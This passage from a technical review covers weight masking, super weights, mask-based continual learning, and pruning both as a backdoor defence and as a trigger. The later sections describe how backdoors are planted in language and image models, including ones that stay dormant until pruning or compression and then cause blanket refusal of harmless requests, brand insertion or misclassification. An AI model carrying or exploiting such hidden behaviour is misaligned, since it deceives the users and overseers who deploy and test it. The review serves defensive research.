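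*Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) fits curves that predict a model's performance from the share of it that pruning removes. It recommends removing at most 60 to 70% for applications that rely on reasoning, but less than 40% for answering questions. How much pruning a model tolerates therefore depends on the task. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, cite a study in which performance stayed stable as pruning went on and then collapsed abruptly.

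### Super weights

Removing a single weight can badly damage a language model, even one that still works after losing a whole layer. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama-7B, which has about 7 billion, to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and the model wrote gibberish. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they instead removed the 7,000 largest of the other weights, accuracy fell by less than one point.

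They call such a weight a super weight, and they found between one and six in each model they list. It is typically one of the outgoing weights of an MLP neuron in an early layer. It multiplies an activation that is already large, adding an enormous value to one entry of the residual stream that persists through the rest of the model. Removing the super weight shifts probability toward common function words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the most likely word without the super weight was "the", at 9.0%.

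In *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu proposes an explanation for why a few huge numbers matter so much. Transformer layers divide the stream by its overall size before processing it, so one huge entry makes all the others small. For example, dividing a stream of (100, 1, 1, 1) by its root mean square, about 50, turns the three ordinary entries into 0.02. If the 100 disappears, they become about 1.15, nearly sixty times larger, and every later layer receives inputs far outside the range that suits its weights. This can't be the whole explanation for super weights, since Yu and colleagues recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy when they removed the weight but restored the huge number by hand.

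Follow-up work has confirmed the effect in particular models, but its extent remains open. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed known super weights from five models, and perplexity rose by a factor of hundreds or more in each. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model can apparently still rank four given answers after losing the ability to write, so multiple-choice tests can understate the damage.

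In five other models, removing the two largest candidate weights had no effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights aren't universal, but they chose these weights by size alone. Since Yu and colleagues had removed thousands of larger weights without harm, the five models may well have super weights that this test missed. In one of the five, Llama-3.2-3B, Datta and colleagues brought scores on most of their tests close to zero by masking about 1,500 weights, or one in two million. Masking the same number of the largest weights did far less harm. Most of the critical weights were in the last layers, while super weights are in early ones, so this looks like a different weakness, though it also involves very few weights.

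### Redundant on average, fragile in places

The clearest evidence that a model can be both redundant and fragile comes from mixture-of-experts models, which replace each large MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 89.6% to 42.4%, but was 89.8% when they removed other experts at random instead. In DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, removing 10 of 15,677 experts reduced the average score on five hard tests from 75.6% to 1.8%, while random removals lowered it by 0.1 points.

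If removing any one of the three critical experts in Qwen3 lowered the score by 15 points, and removing any other expert had no effect, the average loss from removing one expert would be 45/6,144, or about 0.007 points. By that measure, the model would be almost perfectly redundant. Someone who removed three experts at random would hit a critical one about once in 700 tries. Random removal estimates the average effect, and a few tries will almost always miss a rare point of failure.

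The layer-deletion results also fit, because they concern middle layers. The critical experts in Qwen3 are in the second, third and fourth layers, and the super weight of Llama-7B is also near the start, so deleting a layer halfway through leaves these parts in place. Garg and Beck's own experiments don't rule out an indispensable layer either. They switched off all eight heads of one layer in a small model that continues number sequences, and accuracy barely changed, but only as an average over the layers they tried.

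Training may affect how common such points of failure are. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, tested several mixture-of-experts models and found super weights only in Qwen3, in the same three experts. He suggests that training usually spreads the work evenly among experts, and that Qwen3's version of this balancing lets experts specialize more. He hasn't tested this by training models both ways.

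A good average test score is enough to justify pruning only if the method spares the critical parts and the tests cover the behavior that matters. The effects of safety training can also depend on a small share of the weights, so a pruned model needs its own safety evaluation. Ordinary test scores can't replace that evaluation. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025), models with planted behavior became far more harmful after light pruning, although their general scores stayed similar.

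## One network, many tasks: masks that select behaviour, 2018 to 2026

Masks can make one set of weights behave differently for different tasks, whereas the masks in a nested model are meant to give the same behavior at different sizes. Researchers built networks that use masks to switch tasks mainly to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability to do an old task while learning a new one.

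Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization*, measured how bad the forgetting can be. They created each task by scrambling the pixels of the MNIST digit images, using the same scrambling for every image in a task and a different one for each task. Their network reached 98.5% accuracy on any single task. But learning each new task changed weights that the earlier ones needed, so average accuracy across all the tasks learned so far fell to 52.5% after ten tasks and 19.1% after 100, which is not far above chance.

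### Packing tasks into spare weights

In *PackNet*, Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) make room for new tasks by pruning. They start with an image network trained on ImageNet, set the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer to zero, briefly retrain the rest, and permanently freeze them. They then train the zeroed weights on a second task, such as telling bird species apart. The network also uses the frozen weights for this task, but training doesn't change them. Next, they prune 75% of the newly trained weights, freeze the remainder, and train the pruned ones on a third task.

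For each weight, the program stores the number of the task that first used it. To run task 2, it masks every weight first used by task 3 or later. Task 1 also needs a mask, even though its own weights haven't changed, because the newer weights would otherwise add to the same sums. With this mask, the network gives exactly the same outputs for task 1 as it did before it learned the other tasks. Storing the task numbers for four tasks takes two bits per weight, which added 34 megabytes to a 537-megabyte network.

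With 75% pruning throughout, the error rates on birds, cars and flowers were within 2.4 percentage points of those of separately trained networks. The initial pruning raised the ImageNet error from 28.4% to 30.9%. A bigger problem is that each new task has fewer free weights to use. If the first pruning frees half the weights and each later one frees 75% of the newly trained weights, the second task keeps 12.5% of the network's weights, the third 9.4% and the fourth 7.0%.

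### Learning a mask over fixed weights

Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018), in *Piggyback*, leave the original weights unchanged. For each new task, they learn only which weights to switch off and a new final layer for the task's classes. Each mask takes one bit per weight, about 3% of the size of the network. Learning a new task can't make the network forget earlier ones, and the order of the tasks doesn't matter, because the tasks share only weights that never change.

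A network with four weights is enough to show how masks can select different functions. Let the output be

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) + max(0, w₃x₁ + w₄x₂),

with weights (1, −1, −1, 1) and positive inputs.

| Mask | What the network computes | Output for (5, 3) | Output for (3, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | the distance between the inputs | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | the sum of the inputs | 8 | 8 |
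| (1, 1, 0, 0) | how far x₁ exceeds x₂, if at all | 2 | 0 |

Four weights have only 16 possible masks, so we could try them all. With millions of weights, the mask has to be trained, but ordinary training makes small changes, and a mask entry can only be 0 or 1. Mallya and colleagues therefore give each weight a real-valued score r and set its mask entry m to 1 if r is at or above a threshold, and to 0 if it is below. But a small change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the slope of the error with respect to the score is zero and gives no direction for changing the score.

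The solution, which they took from earlier work on networks with binary weights, is to apply the threshold when running the network but ignore it when calculating the gradient. The program works out how the error E would change if m could vary smoothly, and changes r accordingly. For a weight w that carries the input x into a neuron whose summed input is y,

∂E/∂m = (∂E/∂y) · w · x, and r becomes r − η · ∂E/∂m,

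where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each step.

Suppose we want the four-weight network to add. As in Mallya and colleagues' work, all scores start at 0.01 and the threshold is 0.005, so every weight starts on. For the inputs (5, 3), the network outputs 2 instead of 8. If the error is half the squared difference, the gradient for the second weight's mask entry is (2 − 8) × (−1) × 3 = 18. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the score falls by 0.0018 per step. After three steps it is 0.0046, and the weight switches off. Training on (3, 5) switches off the third weight in the same way, which leaves the mask for addition. A weight that is off can still receive a gradient, so it can switch back on if later examples raise its score.

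The gradient is only a rough guide, since it describes a smooth change and the mask entry actually jumps. It works well in practice, as these error rates (in percent) show:

| Task | New final layer only | PackNet, two task orders | Piggyback | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 36.5 | 22.3 / 29.7 | 21.0 | 21.3 |
| Car models | 54.7 | 15.8 / 21.7 | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Flowers | 20.0 | 10.3 / 10.3 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
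| Paintings, by artist | 49.5 | 32.8 / 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.8 |
| Sketches | 58.5 | 28.6 / 24.9 | 22.7 | 23.5 |

Masking did about as well as training a separate network for every task, and it took up 621 megabytes instead of 3,222.

### Masks over units

Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, mask whole units and learn the masks and the weights together. For each task, every unit has an adjustable number v, and its activation is multiplied by a gate

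a = 1 / (1 + exp(−s·v)).

Another way to train an almost binary mask is to raise s during each pass through the data. At the start of the pass, s is 1/400, which puts every gate near ½ and lets training adjust the gates smoothly. By the end, s has risen to 400, so a unit with v = 0.02 has a gate of 0.9997 and one with v = −0.02 has a gate of 0.0003.

To prevent forgetting, the program blocks changes to a weight if earlier tasks use both of the units it connects. Other weights can change freely, because every earlier task masks at least one of the two units, so the weight has no effect on those tasks. The program penalises a new task for using previously unused units, but not for reusing old ones. For each task, it stores one gate per unit, which requires far fewer values than storing one per weight.

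Serrà and colleagues trained a network on eight image datasets in random order. They scored it on a scale where 0 means as accurate as a network trained on all the tasks at once and −1 means no better than guessing. Hard attention scored −0.06 and ordinary training −0.66. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, scored −0.25.

A network that freezes the weights used by earlier tasks eventually runs out of free ones. *AdaHAT* (2026) reports that methods of this kind perform drastically worse once that happens. Instead of freezing the old tasks' weights completely, it makes small, adaptive updates to them. It outperforms the original method, especially on long sequences of tasks, but no longer guarantees that the network's behaviour on old tasks will stay the same.

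Masse and colleagues choose their masks at random instead of learning them. In their method, context-dependent gating, a random 80% of the hidden units are assigned to each task and switched off whenever the network trains on that task or performs it. Only the choice of units has to be stored. A weight between two hidden layers takes part in a task only if both of its units are on, so over 100 tasks it takes part in about four. A weight from an input pixel takes part in about 20. Random gating therefore reduces interference between tasks but doesn't remove it. By itself, it gave an average accuracy of 97.1% after ten scrambled-digit tasks but only 61.4% after 100.

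They therefore combined gating with stabilization, a family of methods that includes elastic weight consolidation. After 100 tasks, the better of two stabilization methods reached 82.3% without gating and 95.4% with it. The benefit was larger on ImageNet, which they split into 100 ten-class tasks that shared the same ten output units. Gating alone reached 28.1% and stabilization alone at most 12.3%, while the best combination reached 52.4%. The ceiling for this network, measured by letting it forget everything between tasks, was 56.5%.

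Networks can sometimes learn to divide their hidden units between tasks without a mask. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, a small network that alternated between two tasks during training developed a separate group of hidden units for each. When it learned the tasks one after the other, it forgot the first unless the researchers set the gates by hand.

### Masks over random weights

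Piggyback's accuracy may come mostly from the trained weights it starts with. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found that a mask can also raise the accuracy of an untrained network. They trained a network on MNIST, then returned to its random initial weights and zeroed all except those that had ended up large after training. The masked network was right nearly 40% of the time, compared with the roughly 10% expected without a mask. Keeping only the large weights that had also kept their original sign raised accuracy to about 80%. Zhou and colleagues call a mask that improves an untrained network in this way a supermask. They suggest that it works because it zeroes weights that training was moving toward zero anyway, and so does part of the training in one step.

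They then trained masks directly, leaving the random weights fixed. Their best masks reached 98.0% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 97.7% for the same network with trained weights. On CIFAR-10, a network with six convolutional layers reached 76.5% with a mask and 78.3% with trained weights.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet. Their method also gives each weight a score and passes the gradient straight to that score, but it keeps the highest-scoring share of each layer rather than using a fixed threshold. They kept 30% of the 69 million weights in a random network, and the remaining network classified 73.3% of the photographs correctly, the same as a standard trained network of about its size. The full network reached 78.1% with trained weights. The random weights had random signs but were all the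 same size within a layer. When they were drawn from a bell curve instead, accuracy was 68.0%.

Their explanation is that a large network has an enormous number of possible masks. If each of S masks has a tiny probability q of giving a good network, the probability that none does is about (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. This is only an intuition, because masks overlap and aren't independent, but it fits the finding that accuracy was best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, where the most masks are possible. Calling such a network untrained is also a little misleading, because although its weights are random, training fitted the mask's 69 million yes-or-no choices to labeled photographs.

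### Choosing a mask when nobody names the task

Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, give each task its own supermask over one random network. The program stores the masks and the random seed needed to recreate the weights. On ImageNet, split into 100 tasks of ten classes, average accuracy was 89.6% with 195 megabytes of storage and 86.4% with 66 megabytes. Using a separate network for each task gave 92.6% but needed 10.2 gigabytes.

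In that test, the program was given the task label for each image. Without the label, it can use the network's confidence, which tends to be higher on the kind of data the mask was trained for. Confidence here means low entropy, where the entropy of the output probabilities p is H = −Σ p log₂ p. With two classes, the entropy is 1 bit if the probabilities are 50% and 50%, and about 0.08 bits if they are 99% and 1%.

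The program could run the network once with each of the k masks and choose the one with the lowest entropy, but this is slow when k is large. Wortsman and colleagues instead blend all the masks together, giving each mask Mᵢ a share αᵢ = 1/k:

p = f(x; W ⊙ Σᵢ αᵢMᵢ).

A single gradient calculation then shows how the entropy would change if each mask had a larger share. The program picks the mask that would lower the entropy fastest and runs the network again with that mask alone.

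One image was often enough to pick the right mask out of 2,500, each for a different scrambling of MNIST's pixels. Accuracy was 94.9% after 250 tasks, compared with 33.9% after only ten tasks for a version of elastic weight consolidation. The method could also learn without being told when one task ended and the next began, by adding a new mask whenever no existing one stood out as a match.

Scrambled digits are a favorable test because the tasks are equally hard and their pixel patterns are completely different. For digits rotated in steps of ten degrees, Wortsman and colleagues used 128 images at a time and eliminated half of the candidate masks at each step. They also had trouble with harder and less uniform tasks, where the network can make confident predictions with a mask meant for a different task. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) likewise calls inferring the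 task difficult, and notes that methods of this kind often assume the task is known.

*ImpressLearn* (2022) argues that Piggyback and supermasks transfer no knowledge between tasks and need more memory for each new task. The first claim is too strong, since Wortsman and colleagues improved their results on CIFAR-100 by starting each new mask from the average of the earlier ones.

### Finding a function or creating one

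Training a mask can produce a function that the intact network did not have. Supermasks show this in random networks, which have no learned functions. Similarly, the four-weight network above computes a distance, but the mask (1, 0, 0, 1) makes it add, even though nothing in the intact network was adding. So if a researcher freezes a trained network, trains a mask on addition problems, and finds that the masked network can add, this result alone does not show that the mask has located a part of the network that already did addition.

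The same question applies to later methods, such as *Causal Head Gating*, that search a trained language model for the units behind one behavior. The risk is probably smaller there, because a mask over a few hundred attention heads has far fewer possible settings than a mask over millions of individual weights.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested whether the masks in their own experiments were creating new functions. They trained a network on a whole problem, froze its weights, and trained a mask on one part of the problem, with a penalty for keeping weights that the part didn't need. They then applied the mask to about half of the layers and left the rest intact. If the mask had created a new function, the masked layers would probably have produced signals that the intact ones couldn't use. In almost every network, accuracy fell only slightly.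 It fell more in a large network with its early layers masked, but not in a smaller network trained on the same problem. Csordás and colleagues suspect the large network had several parallel routes to the answer, and that the mask cut some of them partway through.

This is good evidence that the masks mostly preserved what the networks were already doing. That is also likely because the masks were trained on problems the network could already solve, so keeping the existing solution was an easy way to do well. However, the test wouldn't detect a layer that computed its result differently under the mask but passed it on in the same form.

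Inverting the mask, so that it removes the weights it had kept and restores the rest, provides a second kind of evidence. In one experiment, networks computed two separate sums, a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each. With a mask trained on the first sum, a feed-forward network got 100% of first sums and 1% of second sums right. With the mask inverted, it got 20% of first sums and 94% of second sums right. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, got 2% of first sums and 100% of second sums right with the inverted mask. The original networks therefore needed the removed weights to compute the first sum reliably. General damage can't explain the result, because both networks still got most second sums right.

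### Do networks reuse their parts?

The two sums are the same operation, so a network could learn addition once and use it for both. To make this easier, Csordás and colleagues presented the pairs of numbers one at a time in some of the experiments. The masks for the two sums still had few weights in common, so the networks had in effect learned addition twice.

They also trained networks to add or multiply the same two numbers, with an extra input that indicated which operation to perform. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. Sharing therefore seemed to depend more on whether two tasks had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they needed the same calculation. In the feed-forward network, the mask tended to override the extra input. With the addition mask on, the network usually added even when the input called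 for multiplication.

Csordás and colleagues found a similar result with scrambled digits. They retrained the first layer for each task so that it could undo the scrambling and the rest of the network could be the same for every task. But new tasks shared less than 20% of their weights with earlier ones until the network ran out of free weights. The later layers shared much more when the masks started out biased toward the old weights, so reuse was possible even though ordinary training hadn't produced it.

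Other networks had weights that served only particular cases. Csordás and colleagues trained two language networks, one of them a transformer, to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They then trained masks on examples that included one command by itself but never in combination with others. The masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations, although the remaining examples were enough to work out the rules. The networks had apparently learned separate patterns for some combinations instead of one general rule. In image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a mask trained without airplanes removed much of the ability to recognize them. The masked network tended to misclassify them as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

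Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks reuse so little because the same weights have to both move information to the right place and transform it. To use one adder for two sums, a network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same form and send the answers to different places, which seems hard to learn. Attention solves only part of the problem. A transformer can use the same weights to compute a × b and c × d at different positions in the same layer. But to compute a × b × c, it needs the result of the first multiplication for the second, so the second has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights.

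## Pruning as a defence and as a trigger, 2018 to 2026

A network that uses separate weights for separate tasks might also keep a harmful behavior in separate weights, and pruning them would then remove the behavior. Researchers have mostly tested this idea on backdoors. A backdoor is a behavior that somebody plants in a network during training and that stays hidden until a particular condition occurs, usually a pattern in the input called a trigger. For example, a network might read every traffic sign correctly except those with a certain sticker on them. Few people train their own large networks, and testing a downloaded one on ordinary inputs won't reveal a backdoor, because those inputs don't contain the trigger.

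### Pruning the idle neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) built on an earlier finding that triggers activate neurons that stay idle on clean inputs (those without the trigger), which suggested that the backdoor used spare capacity. A defender who has some clean data but doesn't know the trigger can therefore run the network on that data and delete neurons in order of average activation, lowest first, until accuracy starts to fall.

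Liu and colleagues tested pruning as a defence on three networks with backdoors. One recognized faces, but identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a chosen person. Another recognized spoken digits, but answered with the next digit up when the audio contained a certain noise. The third misclassified traffic signs that had a Post-it note on them. They pruned only the last convolutional layer and stopped when accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by about 4%. Attack success, roughly the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works, fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs. The backdoors failed only after 68 to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't predict that point, so the only option is to keep pruning for as long as accuracy remains acceptable.

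Liu and colleagues then defeated their own defense by training backdoored networks in which triggered and clean inputs activated the same neurons, so deleting idle neurons left the backdoor in place. To counter this attack, they proposed fine-pruning, which deletes the idle neurons and then briefly retrains the rest on clean data. Retraining alone can't change a neuron that clean data never activates, because the gradient for its weights is zero, but it can change a neuron that both clean and triggered inputs activate. At best, fine-pruning reduced attack success to 0% and lowered accuracy by 0.4%. For traffic signs, it reduced attack success only from 99% to 29%.

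In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) look for sensitive neurons instead of idle ones. They multiply each neuron's incoming weights by one factor and its bias (its entry in b) by another, both close to 1, and choose the factors that cause the most errors on clean images. Suppose clean images give a backdoor neuron a weighted input of 2 and its bias is −2.2. The sum is negative, so the neuron outputs 0. If the weights are 20% larger and the bias is 20% closer to zero, the sum becomes 2.4 − 1.76 = 0.64, and the neuron is active without any trigger. In their experiments, such changes caused more errors in backdoored networks than in a normal one, and most of the backdoored networks' errors assigned images to the attacker's chosen class.

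Their defense, adversarial neuron pruning, fits a mask m that makes this quantity small:

α · L(m) + (1 − α) · max L(m, δ).

L(m) is the masked network's error on clean images, L(m, δ) is its error after the neurons' factors change by δ, and the maximum is over all δ up to a fixed size. α sets the balance between accuracy and resistance to these changes. The mask's entries can be anything from 0 to 1 during fitting, and afterwards the program deletes the neurons with low values. Because there is one entry per neuron, the mask for an image network with 11 million weights has only 4,810 entries, and 500 clean images were enough to fit it.

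Across six attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, adversarial neuron pruning with 500 images lowered attack success by an average of 96.44 percentage points and accuracy by 1.47. Fine-pruning with the same images lowered them by 76.33 and 2.00. Fine-pruning was also much less consistent, leaving one attack with a success rate of 0.3% and another with 65.4%, while adversarial neuron pruning left none above 4%.

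### Keeping the backdoor in the inverse mask

When a mask removes a backdoor, the masked units may have produced the backdoor, or the mask may have damaged something else the backdoor depended on. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) train the mask so that applying it removes the backdoor and keeps normal performance, while applying its inverse keeps the backdoor and loses normal performance. Csordás and colleagues had also inverted their masks, but as a check after training.

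A strict inverse would split the network into two working halves that share no channels, which is hardly possible without emptying some layer. Dunnett and colleagues therefore let most channels stay on in both versions.

| Channel | Mask | Inverse mask |
|---|---|---|
| Used by both behaviors | on | on |
| Important only for the normal task | on | off |
| Important only for the backdoor | off | on |

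The defender has no triggered images, so the program makes substitutes by altering each clean image until the full network misclassifies it and the network under the inverse mask gives the same wrong answer. The inverse mask switches off channels that the normal task needs, so these errors are likely to depend on the backdoor. The program then adjusts the mask until the masked network classifies the altered images correctly.

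Dunnett and colleagues report that this works better than earlier pruning methods and about as well as the best methods that retrain the weights, which had generally beaten pruning. It is particularly good at restoring the right answer on triggered images, which attack success doesn't measure. If an attacker wants a car's network to read stop signs as speed limits, and after the repair it reads them as warning signs, attack success is zero but the car still doesn't stop.

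### Backdoors that share their units

Liu and colleagues had to force the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also used. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where this overlap seems to arise without being forced. The researchers studied spiking networks, whose neurons stay silent until their accumulated input crosses a threshold and then send a brief pulse. The networks classified recordings from cameras that register changes in brightness, and the trigger was a shift in the timing of those changes. The researchers planted the backdoor by altering the timing of some training recordings from one class, and they left every label correct.

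They then pruned the second-to-last layer, starting with the neurons that fired least on clean recordings, until accuracy had fallen by 4 points. In three of six combinations of network and dataset, attack success didn't change. The largest drop was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.27 over three training runs, so even that drop could be due to chance.

Riaño and colleagues propose that the network learns to recognize the trigger with neurons that already process clean recordings, so no idle neurons form. The results fit this, although pruning one layer can't rule out idle neurons in earlier layers. Riaño and colleagues also left out the retraining stage of fine-pruning because they expected it to restore accuracy without removing the backdoor. That seems too pessimistic, because Liu and colleagues added retraining specifically to deal with neurons that clean inputs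 and the trigger share.

Evidence from language models is mixed. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) expected backdoors to be easier to prune than general ability. They reasoned that learning from a huge variety of text should spread general ability over many routes through the model, while brief training on one narrow behavior might leave a compact circuit. They pruned their backdoored models in five ways and measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 0.25.

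One backdoor made models answer requests that they would otherwise refuse. Removing half of the attention heads lowered its success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the MLP layers lowered it to 7%. The models kept about three quarters of their MMLU score. Another backdoor made the tone of the answers strongly negative. The same kinds of pruning lowered its success rate from 46% to about 26%, while MMLU fell from 0.58 to about 0.44. After subtracting the MMLU score expected from guessing, the models had kept about 58% of their general ability and 57% of the backdoor's success rate, so by this measure the negative tone was as spread out as their general ability.

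The same subtraction makes the refusal result less impressive. With half of the heads removed, the models kept a little under half of the refusal backdoor's effect and somewhat more than half of their general ability. The backdoor's rate was also low before any heads were removed, so many of these backdoors barely worked even then.

At 90% sparsity, the success rate of the negative-tone backdoor rose to between 61% and 81%, even though MMLU accuracy had fallen to chance. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as the backdoor persisting and sometimes growing stronger. The rise could also be a measurement error, because another language model classified the tone and may have labelled garbled text as negative. Running the same pruned models without the trigger would help distinguish between these explanations.

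### A false label tied to a missing neuron

A backdoor's trigger can be the removal of a neuron rather than something in the input. In *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020) trained image networks to give a chosen label to any image when one particular neuron was missing, and the right label otherwise. Ordinary dropout, by contrast, rewards the right answer whichever units are off. The result shows how freely training can determine what removing a neuron does. The backdoor had little effect on the intact networks' accuracy, which was about 0.2% lower than normal on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1.1% lower on a set of celebrity photographs.

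For the backdoor to work, dropout has to stay on at a low rate after training. If each neuron drops out with probability r, then n chosen neurons in one layer all drop out together with probability rⁿ. Over q queries with the same image, this happens at least once with probability

1 − (1 − rⁿ)^q.

Salem and colleagues used one neuron and a drop rate of 0.1%, so rⁿ = 0.001.

| Queries | Predicted success | Reported success on CIFAR-10 |
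|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 46% |
| 1,500 | 78% | 80% |
| 2,500 | 92% | 92% |

The gap at 500 queries probably comes from how successes were counted. The count seems to include every test image, even the tenth of CIFAR-10 images that belong to the chosen class and get its label anyway. If p is the predicted success rate, the reported rate should then be about 0.1 + 0.9p, which gives 45%, 80% and 93%.

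Salem and colleagues tested a backdoor meant to activate when 50 chosen neurons all drop out at once. With a drop rate of 10%, the probability of this is 10⁻⁵⁰, so the backdoor should practically never activate. They still measured a success rate of about 15% after 5,000 queries. Perhaps losing only some of the neurons was enough, or the images may have received the chosen label for other reasons.

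Methods that search for triggers in the input can't find a backdoor that activates when a chosen neuron is missing. The backdoor is easy to prevent by turning dropout off after training, as is normal, so that dropout never removes the neuron. A defender who has the weights can also mask the neurons one at a time. Masking most neurons will change few answers, while masking the chosen one will give nearly every image the same label. This search becomes impractical if the backdoor needs a particular set of neurons to be missing. A user who prunes the network might delete the chosen neuron, which would leave the backdoor on permanently.

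### Behavior that pruning uncovers

*Fewer Weights, More Problems* describes language models with a planted behavior that pruning activates. Pruning deletes the weights that cancel the behavior and leaves the weights that produce it. Before pruning, the model behaves normally, much as the output of the cancelling pair p and n stayed at 1. Ordinary training can also produce units that oppose each other, but here someone has arranged the weights so that pruning, a routine step, ends the cancellation.

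Pruning raised one model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 2.1% to 98.7%, and raised the share of another model's answers containing a chosen brand name from 0.1% to 99.5%. These are the most extreme cases. For one combination of model and pruning method, the brand name appeared in fewer than 5% of answers after pruning. In *Silent Until Sparse* (2026), Guo, Brau and colleagues put a backdoor in image networks. Its attack success rate rose from under 5% before pruning to over 95% after it, and further training by the user didn't remove the backdoor.

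Pruning is not the only kind of compression that can do this. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, used low-rank approximation, which replaces a table of weights with a similar one built from fewer independent patterns. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to respond to a white square in the corner of an image only after such compression. When they reduced the last layer from ten patterns to eight, attack success rose from 10.0% to 98.4%, while accuracy on ordinary images went from 93.7% to 93.3%. (The 10% at the start is about what one would expect if the square did nothing, since a tenth of the images belong to the target class.)

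These results undercut the assumption behind pruning defenses that removing weights can only remove behavior. A defender who prunes a suspicious model to clean it could instead activate its backdoor.

### Testing the model that will run

The most direct countermeasure is to evaluate the compressed model itself. Users need to test only the version they plan to run, not every version that pruning could produce. If they later prune it further or by a different method, they need to test it again.

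One informative test is to give a model the same ordinary requests before and after compression and compare its responses. Normal pruning also changes behaviour somewhat, so a baseline helps. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, models that nobody had tampered with refused at most 8.7% of harmless requests after the same kinds of pruning, and they inserted the brand name in at most 0.1% of answers. A model that refuses nearly everything after pruning is therefore easy to spot, but a behaviour that appears in one answer in fifty would take many more test prompts to detect.

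Hiding the behavior is also harder in some models than in others. Evans and Tanner gave Phi-2, a Microsoft language model, a backdoor that pruning activates. The backdoor worked on 32% of triggered questions even before pruning. Pruning a fifth of the weights raised this to 99.3% but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.0% to 64.5%. A comparison model with an always-active backdoor lost only 2.5 points. An unusually large loss of ability after light pruning is therefore a reason to look more closely, though a small loss doesn't prove that a model is safe.

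Comparing the original and compressed models on ordinary requests reveals the planted behavior if compression alone brings it out, but not if it also needs a trigger, such as the white square. If a trigger is needed, the defender can still run existing backdoor detection methods on the compressed model, where the backdoor is active, instead of on the original, where it is suppressed. Adversarial neuron pruning, for instance, might then find neurons that push clean images toward one class. It is not known whether the method would work against this kind of backdoor.

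*Fewer Weights, More Problems* also tests ways of preventing or undoing the damage. Many pruning methods run the model on sample text, usually general prose, to estimate which weights matter. In one test, the researchers replaced this text with examples of the model responding safely to harmful requests, so that pruning would better preserve that behaviour. This helped greatly with a method that adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones, although general ability suffered. It made little difference with a method that only deletes weights.

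Restoring the cancelling weights works well if the defender knows which ones they are, but the defender has to guess because planting the behavior changes the scores that would have identified them. Restoring the lowest-scoring weights of the released model was much less effective than restoring the right ones. A defender with a copy of the model from before the tampering could find the right weights, but could use that copy instead.

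Retraining the pruned model on general examples improved its ability but left the planted behavior in place. When the researchers added examples of correct responses to the affected requests, the behavior nearly disappeared after a few training steps. So retraining works if the defender knows what to correct, which is another reason to evaluate the pruned model first. Removing the behavior may have been easier in these tests than it usually is, because the original models had already learned the correct response and retraining only had to recover it. Storing the pruned model's weights at lower precision, another common way to save memory, did not reliably weaken the behavior.

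Each of these defenses has a gap. The attacker must control the weights before release, so a user can also reduce the risk by getting the model from a developer they trust, preferably in a compressed version that the developer has evaluated.

### How large a change a hidden behavior needs

If compression changes the weights only slightly, it may be possible to prove that no hidden behavior can appear on a given input. Evans and Tanner derive such a guarantee from γ, the logit margin over the highest-scoring wrong class. Let ‖Δθ‖ be the size of the change in the weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Let L be the sensitivity of the network, a limit on how far its list of scores can move per unit of change in the weights. The list can then move by at most L‖Δθ‖. The margin is the difference between two scores, and it shrinks fastest if one falls while the other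 rises by the same amount, which makes it shrink by √2 times the distance moved. The predicted class can therefore change only if

γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖.

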